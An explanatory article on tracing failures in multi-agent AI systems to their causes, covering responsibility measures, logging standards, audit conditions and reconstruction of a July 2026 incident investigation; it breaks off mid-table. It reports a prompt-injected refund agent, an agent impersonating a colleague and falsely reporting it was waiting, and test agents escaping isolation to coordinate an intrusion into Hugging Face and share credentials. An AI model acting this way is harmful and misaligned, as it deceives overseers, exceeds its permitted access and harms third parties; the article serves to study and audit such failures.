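# Attributing outcomes to components in multi-step AI agent systems: causal responsibility and reconstruction from incomplete records

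## Runs, components and what attribution asks

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Larger systems split the work among several models, each with its own role, and place tools, automatic checks and people between them. A *component* is any part of such a system that makes a distinct decision, whether a model in a role, a tool, a checker or a person. A *run* is one execution of the system on one task, from the first input to the outcome. A *step* is one action by one component within a run, and a *trace* is the step-by-step record of a run.

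Attribution means working back from an outcome to the components that caused it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine several language models, defines the task for failures as identifying the responsible agent and the step at which the failure entered, given the complete trace of a failed run. Engineers can use the answer to decide what to repair, and it matters to anyone who has to explain the damage or pay for it. But the definition is limited to one agent and one step, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that most existing methods assume a single cause with a single effect. Some outcomes do not fit that assumption. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole and that no agent shows on its own.

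An investigator can also leave a component off the list. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the raw text of 58 failed runs of one agent team. In 26 of them, a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating model. The surrounding program then emitted a final answer that no agent had written, so a label that names an agent doesn't describe the failure well.

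### The step that acts and the step that decides

The cause of a harmful action often lies outside the step that performed it. That step is usually easy to find in a trace, because it paid the money, deleted the file or sent the message. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, so a developer who repairs the code around that call leaves the fault in place.

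The distance between a decision and the visible failure it leads to can be much greater. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting is the visible failure, but the decision behind it came near the start of the run.

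Wang and colleagues measured this distance in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that started failures were mainly errors of reasoning and planning. A model also sorted the originating mistakes from the downstream ones in this study, and a second model agreed with it reasonably but not closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1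 is perfect).

Even "where the error entered" can mean more than one thing. For 88 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, people had already labelled a *decisive error*, defined in that benchmark as the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and in 37 of the 88 runs they chose an earlier step. They do not count this as a disagreement, because the two labels are defined differently. Agents can also recover from a first mistake. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, they went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one.

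### A refund system with three components

For example, in a system small enough to work out by hand, three components handle a customer's request for a refund on an order that does not qualify.

- The *reader* summarises the order. With probability 0.2 the summary is wrong and presents the order as eligible.
- The *planner* receives the summary and decides whether to propose a refund. It proposes one with probability 0.9 after a wrong summary and 0.1 after a right one.
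- The *checker* rules on a proposal and approves it with probability 0.5.

The system pays a refund automatically once the checker approves it. In the run under study, the reader misread the order, the planner proposed a refund, the checker approved it, and the system paid.

All three erred, in the sense that each produced something it should not have produced for this order. But the planner's *information state*, meaning all the information it had when it acted, included a summary that presented the order as eligible, so a refund was the sensible proposal. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at that point. By their rule, the planner may not have made a mistake.

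### What happened, what caused it, how much, and who answers

People who ask "who was responsible for this refund?" may be asking any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

They may simply want to know what happened. In the refund run, the answer is a summary, a proposal, an approval and a payment, in that order, but such a sequence can be hard to establish. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical log that shows one agent calling an outside service but omits that another agent had delegated the task. The paper adds that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. A log of the refund run could list the summary and the proposal without showing whether the planner used the summary.

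To find what *caused* the refund, we have to compare the run with one that did not happen, for example by asking whether the system would have paid if the summary had been right. Triantafyllou (2023), in *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, illustrates the difficulty with traffic lights controlled by a separate agent at each intersection. If a driver waits too long at one intersection, the agent there may have made a mistake, or earlier mistakes elsewhere may have already made the delay unavoidable. An *actual cause* is an action, or a smallest set of actions, that brought about this outcome in this run under a stated definition. The definitions differ mainly over cases with back-up causes or several sufficient causes.

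When an outcome has several causes, we can ask how much each contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both, but a single vote seems to matter less in the 11–0 election. Their *degree of responsibility* measures how pivotal an action was on a scale from 0 to 1. The *Shapley value* instead divides a total effect among the components, giving each its average added effect over all orders of adding them.

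Blame depends on what an agent knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to bear, given its uncertainty before it acted. They describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each thinks it equally likely that any of the ten has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also consider a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but it may be high given what the doctor should have known, and a court may well care more about the second.

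Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives and their cost. To compare the action taken with an alternative, they start from δ, the amount by which the action raised the probability of the bad outcome (or zero if it did not raise it). They then scale it down:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

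N is a constant larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The final score is the highest over all alternatives. Under this account, someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying gets little blame, although δ is 1. A checker that could have opened the order record in a second gets more blame than one that would have had to phone the warehouse. The planner gets little blame for a different reason. The system would not have paid without its proposal, but its summary gave it little ground to expect an undue refund.

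Legal liability adds duties, which the law can set in more than one way. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a model based on intention, which requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, with one based on negligence, which depends on whether the party caused the damage and whether the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. The parties are people and companies. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

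A court can sometimes decide who pays without finding out which component failed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove fault. Where technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. If several companies are liable, the claimant can pursue any one of them for the whole sum. (The refund itself would fall outside the directive, which compensates natural persons for injury, damaged property and lost data, and not a merchant for a mistaken payment.)

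Air-accident investigation separates questions of cause from questions of blame. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that inquiries under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention exist only to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame or liability. Mixing the two questions tends to harm people. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns of human operators who are held liable for failures they could not have prevented. If the checker in the refund system were an employee who saw only the planner's proposal, the trace would show that employee's approval as the last decision before the money left.

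### Equations, chance and interventions

The causal question needs an explicit account of how each step depends on the ones before it. The standard tool is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations that fix each variable from its direct causes and a *noise term*. The noise term is the unrecorded chance element that, together with the inputs, fixes what a component did. The refund system forms a simple chain:

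order → reader's summary → planner's proposal → checker's approval → refund

The summary, the proposal and the approval each have their own noise term. The reader's noise term can be pictured as a random number between 0 and 1, with the summary wrong whenever the number is below 0.2. In a real agent, much of the noise comes from sampling, since a language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Shah points out that some variation remains even at the setting that should remove this randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way providers process requests in batches. Once the noise terms have values, the equations have exactly one solution.

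An *intervention* sets one variable by hand and lets everything downstream respond. In the equations, the investigator replaces the formula for that variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from searching the archive for runs in which the variable happened to have that value. Suppose badly scanned orders caused errors in both the reader and the checker. Archived runs with right summaries would then also be the runs with clean scans, and comparing them with the other runs would attribute some of the checker's improvement to the reader. Setting the summary by hand while keeping the same scan avoids this error.

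A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular run had one thing been different. To work it out, we keep the noise terms at their values from that run, make the intervention and solve the equations again. "How often would the system pay if the reader were always right?" is a question about interventions, and repeated trials can answer it. "Would it have paid this time?" is a counterfactual question and is harder to answer, because the trace shows what the planner did with a wrong summary but not what would have happened with a right one under the same noise.

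Reasonable methods will attribute the refund to different components in the run. Looking for the earliest deviation leads to the reader, while looking for the last decision that could still have stopped the payment leads to the checker. A third method is to look for any component whose correction would certainly have prevented the refund, and both the planner and the checker qualify. The stated probabilities don't show this for the reader, because the planner sometimes proposes a refund even after a correct summary. An investigator who writes that "the reader caused it" should therefore also say which definition of cause they are using.

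### What an investigator may see

Any of these methods needs evidence, and different parties hold different pieces of it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that can help to explain an incident. For the refund system, the main layers would look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it would hold | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The summary, proposal, approval and payment | The company running the system; the customer sees only the payment |
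| Inputs | Each model's instructions, the customer's message, the text passed from one component to the next | The company, and the model's developer for any instructions it adds |
| Tool results | The order record as the database returned it | The company or the tool's provider |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers | The model's developer, who may not share it |
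| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it produced its output | Whoever has direct access to the model itself |
| Environment | The state of the orders, the refund policy and the account before and after the run | Several parties, and it keeps changing |

An *output-only log* contains only the first layer. A *full trace* also contains each component's inputs, the tool results and the configuration, such as the model version and sampling settings. Even a full trace can omit facts about the environment. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a web browser, where snapshots of the browser may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

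*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that signs of intent often appear in the chain of thought before any outward action, which makes it attractive evidence. But the chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also observe that public incident databases usually lack it. To examine activations, an investigator needs access to the model's internals, preferably in the same version running under the same conditions.

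If the log of the refund run contained only outputs, an investigator would read that the order was eligible, that the planner proposed a refund and that the checker approved it, and every line would look correct. To find the reader's error, the investigator would have to compare the summary with the order record. They would also need the checker's inputs and tool calls to tell whether the checker had that record when it approved the refund.

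## What the record of a run contains and what gaps cost

An investigator can compare the reader's summary with the order record only if someone arranged beforehand to keep both. Logging tools often omit inputs by default, although attribution depends heavily on them.

### How a trace is made

One way to record a run is to capture the traffic between the agent system and its models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* to build TraceElephant, a benchmark of failed runs. They set up each system to send its model requests to a small intermediary program instead of directly to the provider. The program stores each request, including all messages and sampling settings, and forwards it, then stores the response and passes it back. This requires no changes to the agents' code.

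This kind of proxy captures exactly what each model received, but it can miss a component that acts without calling a model. In the refund system, the payment runs automatically after the approval, so it might never pass through the proxy. Developers can capture such steps by adding recording code to the components or by routing tool calls through a gate that logs each one before it runs.

Tracing software usually stores each operation as a *span*, a record with a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of the operation that started it (its parent). The parent links form a tree. The tree for the refund run might have one span for the whole run, with child spans for the reader, the planner, the checker and the payment. It would show that one program started all four and in what order, but it would not link the summary to the proposal.

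### What OpenTelemetry and PROV-AGENT record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, and its conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of the fields in a span. For every model call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation type and the provider. It requires other fields when they apply, such as the requested model, the conversation ID and the random seed. It recommends recording the sampling settings, the token counts and the name of the model that responded, which may differ from the one requested.

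Instructions, input messages, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results are all "opt-in" fields in the conventions. OpenTelemetry advises tool makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this content is often large and sensitive, and storing it may be expensive or raise regulatory problems. The default record therefore contains less than an output-only log. For the refund run, it would show which models ran, for how long and with how many tokens, but not the summary or the proposal. Operators who want the text can put it on the spans. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access controls and recording only a reference to it.

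OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's name, identifier, description and version. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists a count of the tokens a model used for reasoning. A tool call's identifier can link a result to the request that produced it. But none of the listed fields identifies which earlier output a step relied on.

The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells an AI gateway, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August the repository still had "Development" status and no official release. Investigators who compare logs from different dates should check which version each log follows.

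A *provenance graph* records what was derived from what. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how data was produced. PROV has three kinds of node: data, processes, and the people or software responsible for the processes. Its links record, for example, that a process used one piece of data and generated another. PROV-AGENT adds nodes for AI agents, tool executions and model calls. Each model call links to its prompt, its response and a description of the model that includes its name, provider and temperature. The software also records where each task ran and the load on the hardware.

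In such a graph of the refund run, an investigator could follow the links back from the payment to the approval, the proposal, the summary and the order record. They could also start from the faulty summary and find everything derived from it.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, an agent chooses the control settings using scores given to a physics model's predictions. Each choice affects the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the print. The demonstration shows how to retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, but it does not measure how often such a search finds the origin of an error. The first implementation records only an identifier and a name for each agent. The schema has fields for model and tool versions,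 but until the software fills them, the graph won't show whether a tool changed between two runs.

### Order and dependence

Even a link recording that a step "used" some data shows only that the data went into the step. A model can ignore part of its prompt, so the data may not have affected the output.

Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, describes a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the run fails although every step ran in the right order. The order comes free with any trace, but the dependence on the price does not. Zhao therefore grades each dependency link by the evidence for it:

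- An *observed* link rests on an access that the trace shows, such as a step that edits a named file.
- A *declared* link comes from extra logging of what each step read and wrote.
- An *inferred* link rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step used every earlier step.

Observed links can still overstate dependence between steps. In one set of database runs, Zhao had to link each important write to every earlier read because the traces did not show which read the write had used. Zhao describes an observed link as evidence that two steps accessed the same resource, not proof that one relied on the other.

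Zhao also tested whether such links help predict failure in six collections of runs. The baseline, a simple statistical model, used only counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Adding four measures of the dependency links improved its predictions in three collections. Zhao then rewired the links, keeping the number of earlier steps that each step depended on but changing which ones. The rewired links predicted failure about as well as the recovered ones, with no reliable difference in any collection.

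This result is narrow, because two of the four measures cannot change under that rewiring and predicting a failure is a different task from tracing one to its source. But it suggests that the links an analyst recovers from a log may be weaker evidence of dependence than they appear to be in a diagram.

### The refund run with the summary missing

If the refund system never logged the reader's summary, the investigator would know that the order did not qualify, that the planner proposed a refund and that the checker approved it, but not what the summary said.

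This could have happened in two ways. The reader could have misread the order and the planner followed the summary, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Or the summary could have been right and the planner proposed a refund anyway, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So:

P(reader erred, given the proposal) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The checker approves half of all proposals in both cases, so its approval doesn't change the figure. An investigator who always blamed the reader would be wrong in about 31% of such runs. If the log included the summary and the order record, the investigator wouldn't need to estimate which component was at fault.

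Logging more events would not improve the estimate if the existing record already implies them. The payment alone implies a proposal and an approval, so an investigator who saw only the payment would also arrive at 0.69. The estimate also depends on error rates that no single log contains. If the reader misread 5% of orders instead of 20%, the probability would fall to 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32, and the planner would become the more likely source of the error.

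### What missing inputs cost in real systems

TraceElephant allows a similar comparison on real agent systems. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs and built the benchmark from the 220 that failed. Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, and the benchmark counts its planning, coordination and tool-use modules as separate components.

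For each run, the trace contains the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. For each step, it contains the component's name, its complete input and its output. If the step used a tool, the trace normally also contains the tool's name, arguments, result and status. Each trace comes with a runnable copy of the system.

Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each failed run. The decisive step is the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake, the run was still recoverable until that component missed it, so the later component is labelled responsible. In the refund run, that would be the checker, if checking eligibility was its job.

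The labellers first worked independently. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. The accuracy figures below therefore measure agreement with the labellers' judgements, some of which were hard to make even with the full trace.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the traces and asked the language model GPT-4o to find the responsible component and step. They gave it the correct answer to the task or the software's test results, and let it open individual steps on demand. "Run-level information" in the table means the task, the configuration and the system's design.

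| What the model could read | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No run-level information | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither (outputs only) | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Compared with outputs alone, full traces improved component accuracy by 12 percentage points and step accuracy by 13, which are relative gains of 22% and 76%. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information is therefore true only in relative terms. Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy more than removing the run-level information did. A second method, which gave the model the whole trace at once, showed the same pattern.

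I would put more weight on these differences than on the accuracy levels, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better.

Even with the full trace, the model identified the wrong step in 70% of runs. Re-running the system from the suspected steps raised step accuracy to only 33%.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Chen and colleagues divided its failures into thirds by when the decisive step occurred. Step accuracy was 8% for the earliest third and 52% for the latest. They suggest that an early planning mistake may go unnoticed until something breaks later, while late failures tend to leave concrete evidence nearby.

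Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older benchmark whose logs contain only outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of its 184 cases, developers could not reliably attribute the failure. For one case, they re-ran the original system to restore the inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

### Five conditions for an audit

People use a record to find the faulty step, but an auditor may also need it to decide whether the system broke a rule, and to defend that decision to someone who disputes it. Nian and colleagues list five conditions a record must meet for this purpose. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund system.

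| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | A refund log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the system did | It lists a payment but not the amount or the order |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, approvals and handovers | It omits an earlier proposal that the checker rejected |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | It omits the summary on which the planner had to act |
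| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the immediate actor back to whoever started the task | It names the payment service and nothing before it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record | It sits in a table that staff can edit without leaving a mark |

A log that lists every action does well on a simple count, but if it omits the arguments and results, nobody can reconstruct any of those actions. Two logs may each cover 90% of a run's phases, although one is missing a single step and the other a thousand. A missing phase may never have happened, or the system may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but they regard the measurement problem as open. They argue that the five conditions are enough but do not offer a formal proof.

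The central proposition concerns rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking a record against such a rule has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Each rule needs certain fields, and certain steps could supply them. If any needed field is missing from the entries for all of those steps, the rule is undecidable. This follows because a rule is decidable only if the entries together contain every field it needs.

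Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It matters in practice because whoever designs the log's format also decides which questions an auditor can later answer, however many events the system records. For example, one rule lets the planner propose a refund only if the summary presents the order as eligible. Without the summary, an investigator can estimate a probability of 0.69 that the planner complied, but cannot determine from the log whether it did.

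### Protecting the record, and what it costs

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
- **Level 2:** each entry is linked to the others by a hash, a short code computed from its content, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
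- **Level 3:** the system also signs entries or batches digitally, so that an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them.

The system has to protect a record from the moment it writes it, because a signature added later shows only that nobody has changed the record since the signing. Signing also doesn't make a record complete, since a log can be signed with the summary missing. Later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace anywhere. Hidden statistical marks in generated text can help identify which agent wrote a passage, but they cannot recover a missing approval.

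Nian and colleagues tested whether good records slow agents down, using Aegis, a gate that some of them had built. Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans the arguments, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. It also writes a signed and hash-linked record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the delay is negligible by comparison.

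The figure comes from the research group's own tool and covers only the delay per tool call, not the storage and privacy concerns that lead OpenTelemetry to leave content out by default. Aegis is also more reliable at recording which component made a call than at recording the chain of delegation behind it. In the refund system, it could record the payment reliably without showing why the planner had proposed it.

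The law will require some operators to keep logs. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems it does not list specific fields, which leaves open whether a log must contain every component's inputs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An ordinary shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Nian and colleagues point out that comprehensive audit records may conflict with the principle of data minimisation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but they do not work out how to reconcile the two.

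## Rebuilding the path of decisions from incomplete records

Investigators rarely design the logs they work from, and they usually arrive after the event, when the evidence is scattered and incomplete. Nian and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* that if several companies run parts of one system, each may hold only its own piece of the trace. Investigators then have to put the events in order, link each message to its writer and readers, and fill gaps from the surrounding record. After that, they have to estimate how much is missing and check whether anyone altered the surviving records.

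Investigating an incident from July 2026 required all of this work at once. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's premises for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model usage for the analysis and could remove non-public information from the report.

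The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up. The investigators pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The board showed when a message appeared but not why anyone wrote it. The second source was about 1,300 traces, which METR calls transcripts. Each contained one agent's actions and chain of thought, often running to many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but gave no times for individual steps.

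### Putting events in order

It may seem enough to sort all the entries by their timestamps. But components on different machines have different clocks, and clocks are never perfectly accurate. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, therefore defined an order that does not depend on clocks at all. Event a *happened before* event b if one of these conditions holds:

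- Both events belong to the same process (in our terms, the same component), and a came first.
- Event a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- A chain of such links leads from a to b.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Suppose a manager changed the refund policy on another computer while the planner was writing its proposal, and no message about the change had reached the planner. The change and the proposal are concurrent, so the change could not have affected the proposal, even if its timestamp is earlier.

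Lamport notes that "a happened before b" means that a could have affected b. The relation can therefore rule out causes but can't establish them.

A log that lists every event in a single sequence can put events in an order they didn't have. Lamport shows this with *logical clocks*, which are counters kept by each process. A process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. If a happened before b, a has the lower number, but we can't infer from a lower number that a happened before b, because the two may be concurrent. Sorting by these numbers, with an arbitrary rule for ties, gives a complete sequence. A different set of valid counters could give a different sequence, and only the happened-before relation is the same in all of them. Someone who reads a merged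 log from top to bottom may therefore mistake two arbitrarily ordered events for cause and effect.

The rule that nobody can receive a message before its sender sends it also helps to repair clocks that disagree. Suppose the planner asks the reader for a summary and gets one back, and the log shows these times:

| Event | Whose clock | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sends the request | Planner | 10:01:30 |
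| Reader receives the request | Reader | 10:03:45 |
| Reader sends the summary | Reader | 10:04:00 |
| Planner receives the summary | Planner | 10:02:00 |

The summary seems to arrive 2 minutes before the reader sent it, so the reader's clock must be at least 2 minutes ahead of the planner's. The request seems to take 2 minutes and 15 seconds. If the reader's clock were further ahead than that, the reader would have received the request before the planner sent it. The reader's clock is therefore between 2 minutes and 2 minutes 15 seconds ahead, provided the difference stayed constant during the exchange. More messages in both directions would narrow the range.

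All of this assumes the investigator knows every channel components can use to communicate. An investigator who believed OpenAI's agents were isolated would have treated the steps of any two agents as concurrent. The discovery of the message board showed that a post by one agent could have affected any step another agent took after reading it.

### Dating steps that have no timestamp

OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the times of individual steps within the available time and computing budget. The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or receiving a fresh response from a website. A script collected these moments and discarded any that conflicted with the trace's start and end times or with the order of its entries. It then spaced the entries evenly between consecutive known times.

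If entry 100 is known to be from 14:00 and entry 120 from 14:10, linear interpolation gives entry 105 the time 14:02:30. This goes wrong when steps differ greatly in length. If entry 101 was a tool call that ran for eight minutes, entry 105 came after 14:08.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the known times around it and compared the two. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds. 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

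The typical error in the whole dataset is probably larger. METR points out that known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has close neighbours. The test provides little information about accuracy in long stretches without a known time, or at the beginnings and ends of traces, where an estimate may be off by hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 steps. The ten times that agents had seen were right to within a few seconds, and the ten estimated ones to within a few minutes.

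Timestamp errors of a few minutes hardly matter for an account of how the attack grew from hour to hour, but they matter more for deciding which agent did something first. METR found at least three agents that seemed to have worked out a technique before the agent whose version spread on the board. They may have advertised it less well, but METR also considers it possible that the timestamps were wrong. Where one trace shows an agent reading another agent's post, Lamport's relation gives the order without timestamps.

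### Linking messages to their writers and readers

To find such links, the investigators had a language model go through every trace in portions and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each portion. A read counted only if the agent engaged with the message in some way, which is stronger evidence of dependence than a record that the text was in its input. Matching the writes with the reads produced a database of about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. METR thinks this is an overcount, partly because of duplicates but mostly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

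The agents chose their own names on the board, and at first the investigators did not know whether one name always meant one agent. With a fuller set of traces, they could find the writer of almost any message, and the names turned out to be mostly consistent. One exception came on 13 July, when an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then started signing messages digitally, and METR counted 429 signed messages under 19 names by the end of that day. A valid signature shows that a message came from someone who held the same key as before. But nothing outside the board connected a key to a particular agent, so an investigator would still need the traces to identify the writer.

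Records of what each agent read can help separate influence from coincidence. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a "mailbox", a place on the board where others could leave messages for it. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one too. METR concluded that the second agent had invented the idea independently, because its chain of thought described a mailbox as a new convention that it might introduce. The timing alone would have suggested copying. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after the second mailbox was created, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and then made its own.

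The investigators also traced chains of delegation. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated, directly or through other agents, with a single coordinating agent. This measures how far the coordinator's requests spread, but an agent that received an assignment may have done something else.

Some links in these chains have less evidence behind them than others. METR traces the search for Hugging Face credentials to the agent that had started the board and asked on it whether anyone had some. About a day later, another agent found working credentials and posted them. METR thinks a third agent had passed the assignment on to the finder, because the finder wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to report to that agent, but METR cites no message that confirms this.

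### Inferring steps that the record omits

When a step's output is missing from the log, the next step's recorded input often contains a copy. If the refund log lacks the reader's output but contains the planner's input, the investigator can find the summary there. If both are missing, the investigator has only the previous section's estimate, a 0.69 probability that the reader erred.

In the Hugging Face case, many gaps came from *container resets*. A container is the closed-off software environment in which an agent works. A reset returned it to an earlier state, erasing the most recent part of the trace and the agent's memory of it, but messages already on the board remained as evidence of the erased steps. METR found one agent whose chain of thought mentioned messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

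Other traces stopped too early. In one case, a background program that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's trace ended. METR thinks the agent was probably still running and the end of its trace is missing, but says the agent may instead have finished while its container kept running.

Working out why an agent stopped is harder. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others against a risky experiment after several volunteers had gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped in the five minutes before the warning. The next highest count for any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours was four. This supports the view that the volunteers had crashed their own runs, but the investigators did not have time to confirm it in the traces.

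METR used similar reasoning about the early hours of 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and concluded that an outside process had probably shut them down. If the agents' budgets had been about to run out together, some of them would probably have discussed it, and the investigators saw no such discussion. The attack lost its main coordinators at that point, and it would probably be wrong to attribute that loss to a decision by any agent.

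### Estimating how much is missing

The investigators could not count the missing traces directly, so they checked the traces against the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the traces for the agent that had written each one. A complete set of traces would include the writer of every message. A shop could check its logs the same way, by picking 100 refunds from its bank statement and looking for the run that produced each.

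During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only 3. OpenAI searched more closely and found the writers of 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to their writers.

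METR warned in its draft that it could be missing important events. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 traces, some of which they already had. This time the traces were selected by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators tied 99 to an agent, and for 93 of these they found the exact action that wrote the message. The intervals in the table were calculated from the sample sizes and are not METR's.

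| Traces available | Messages tested | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 traced to a writer (20%) | 7% to 45% |
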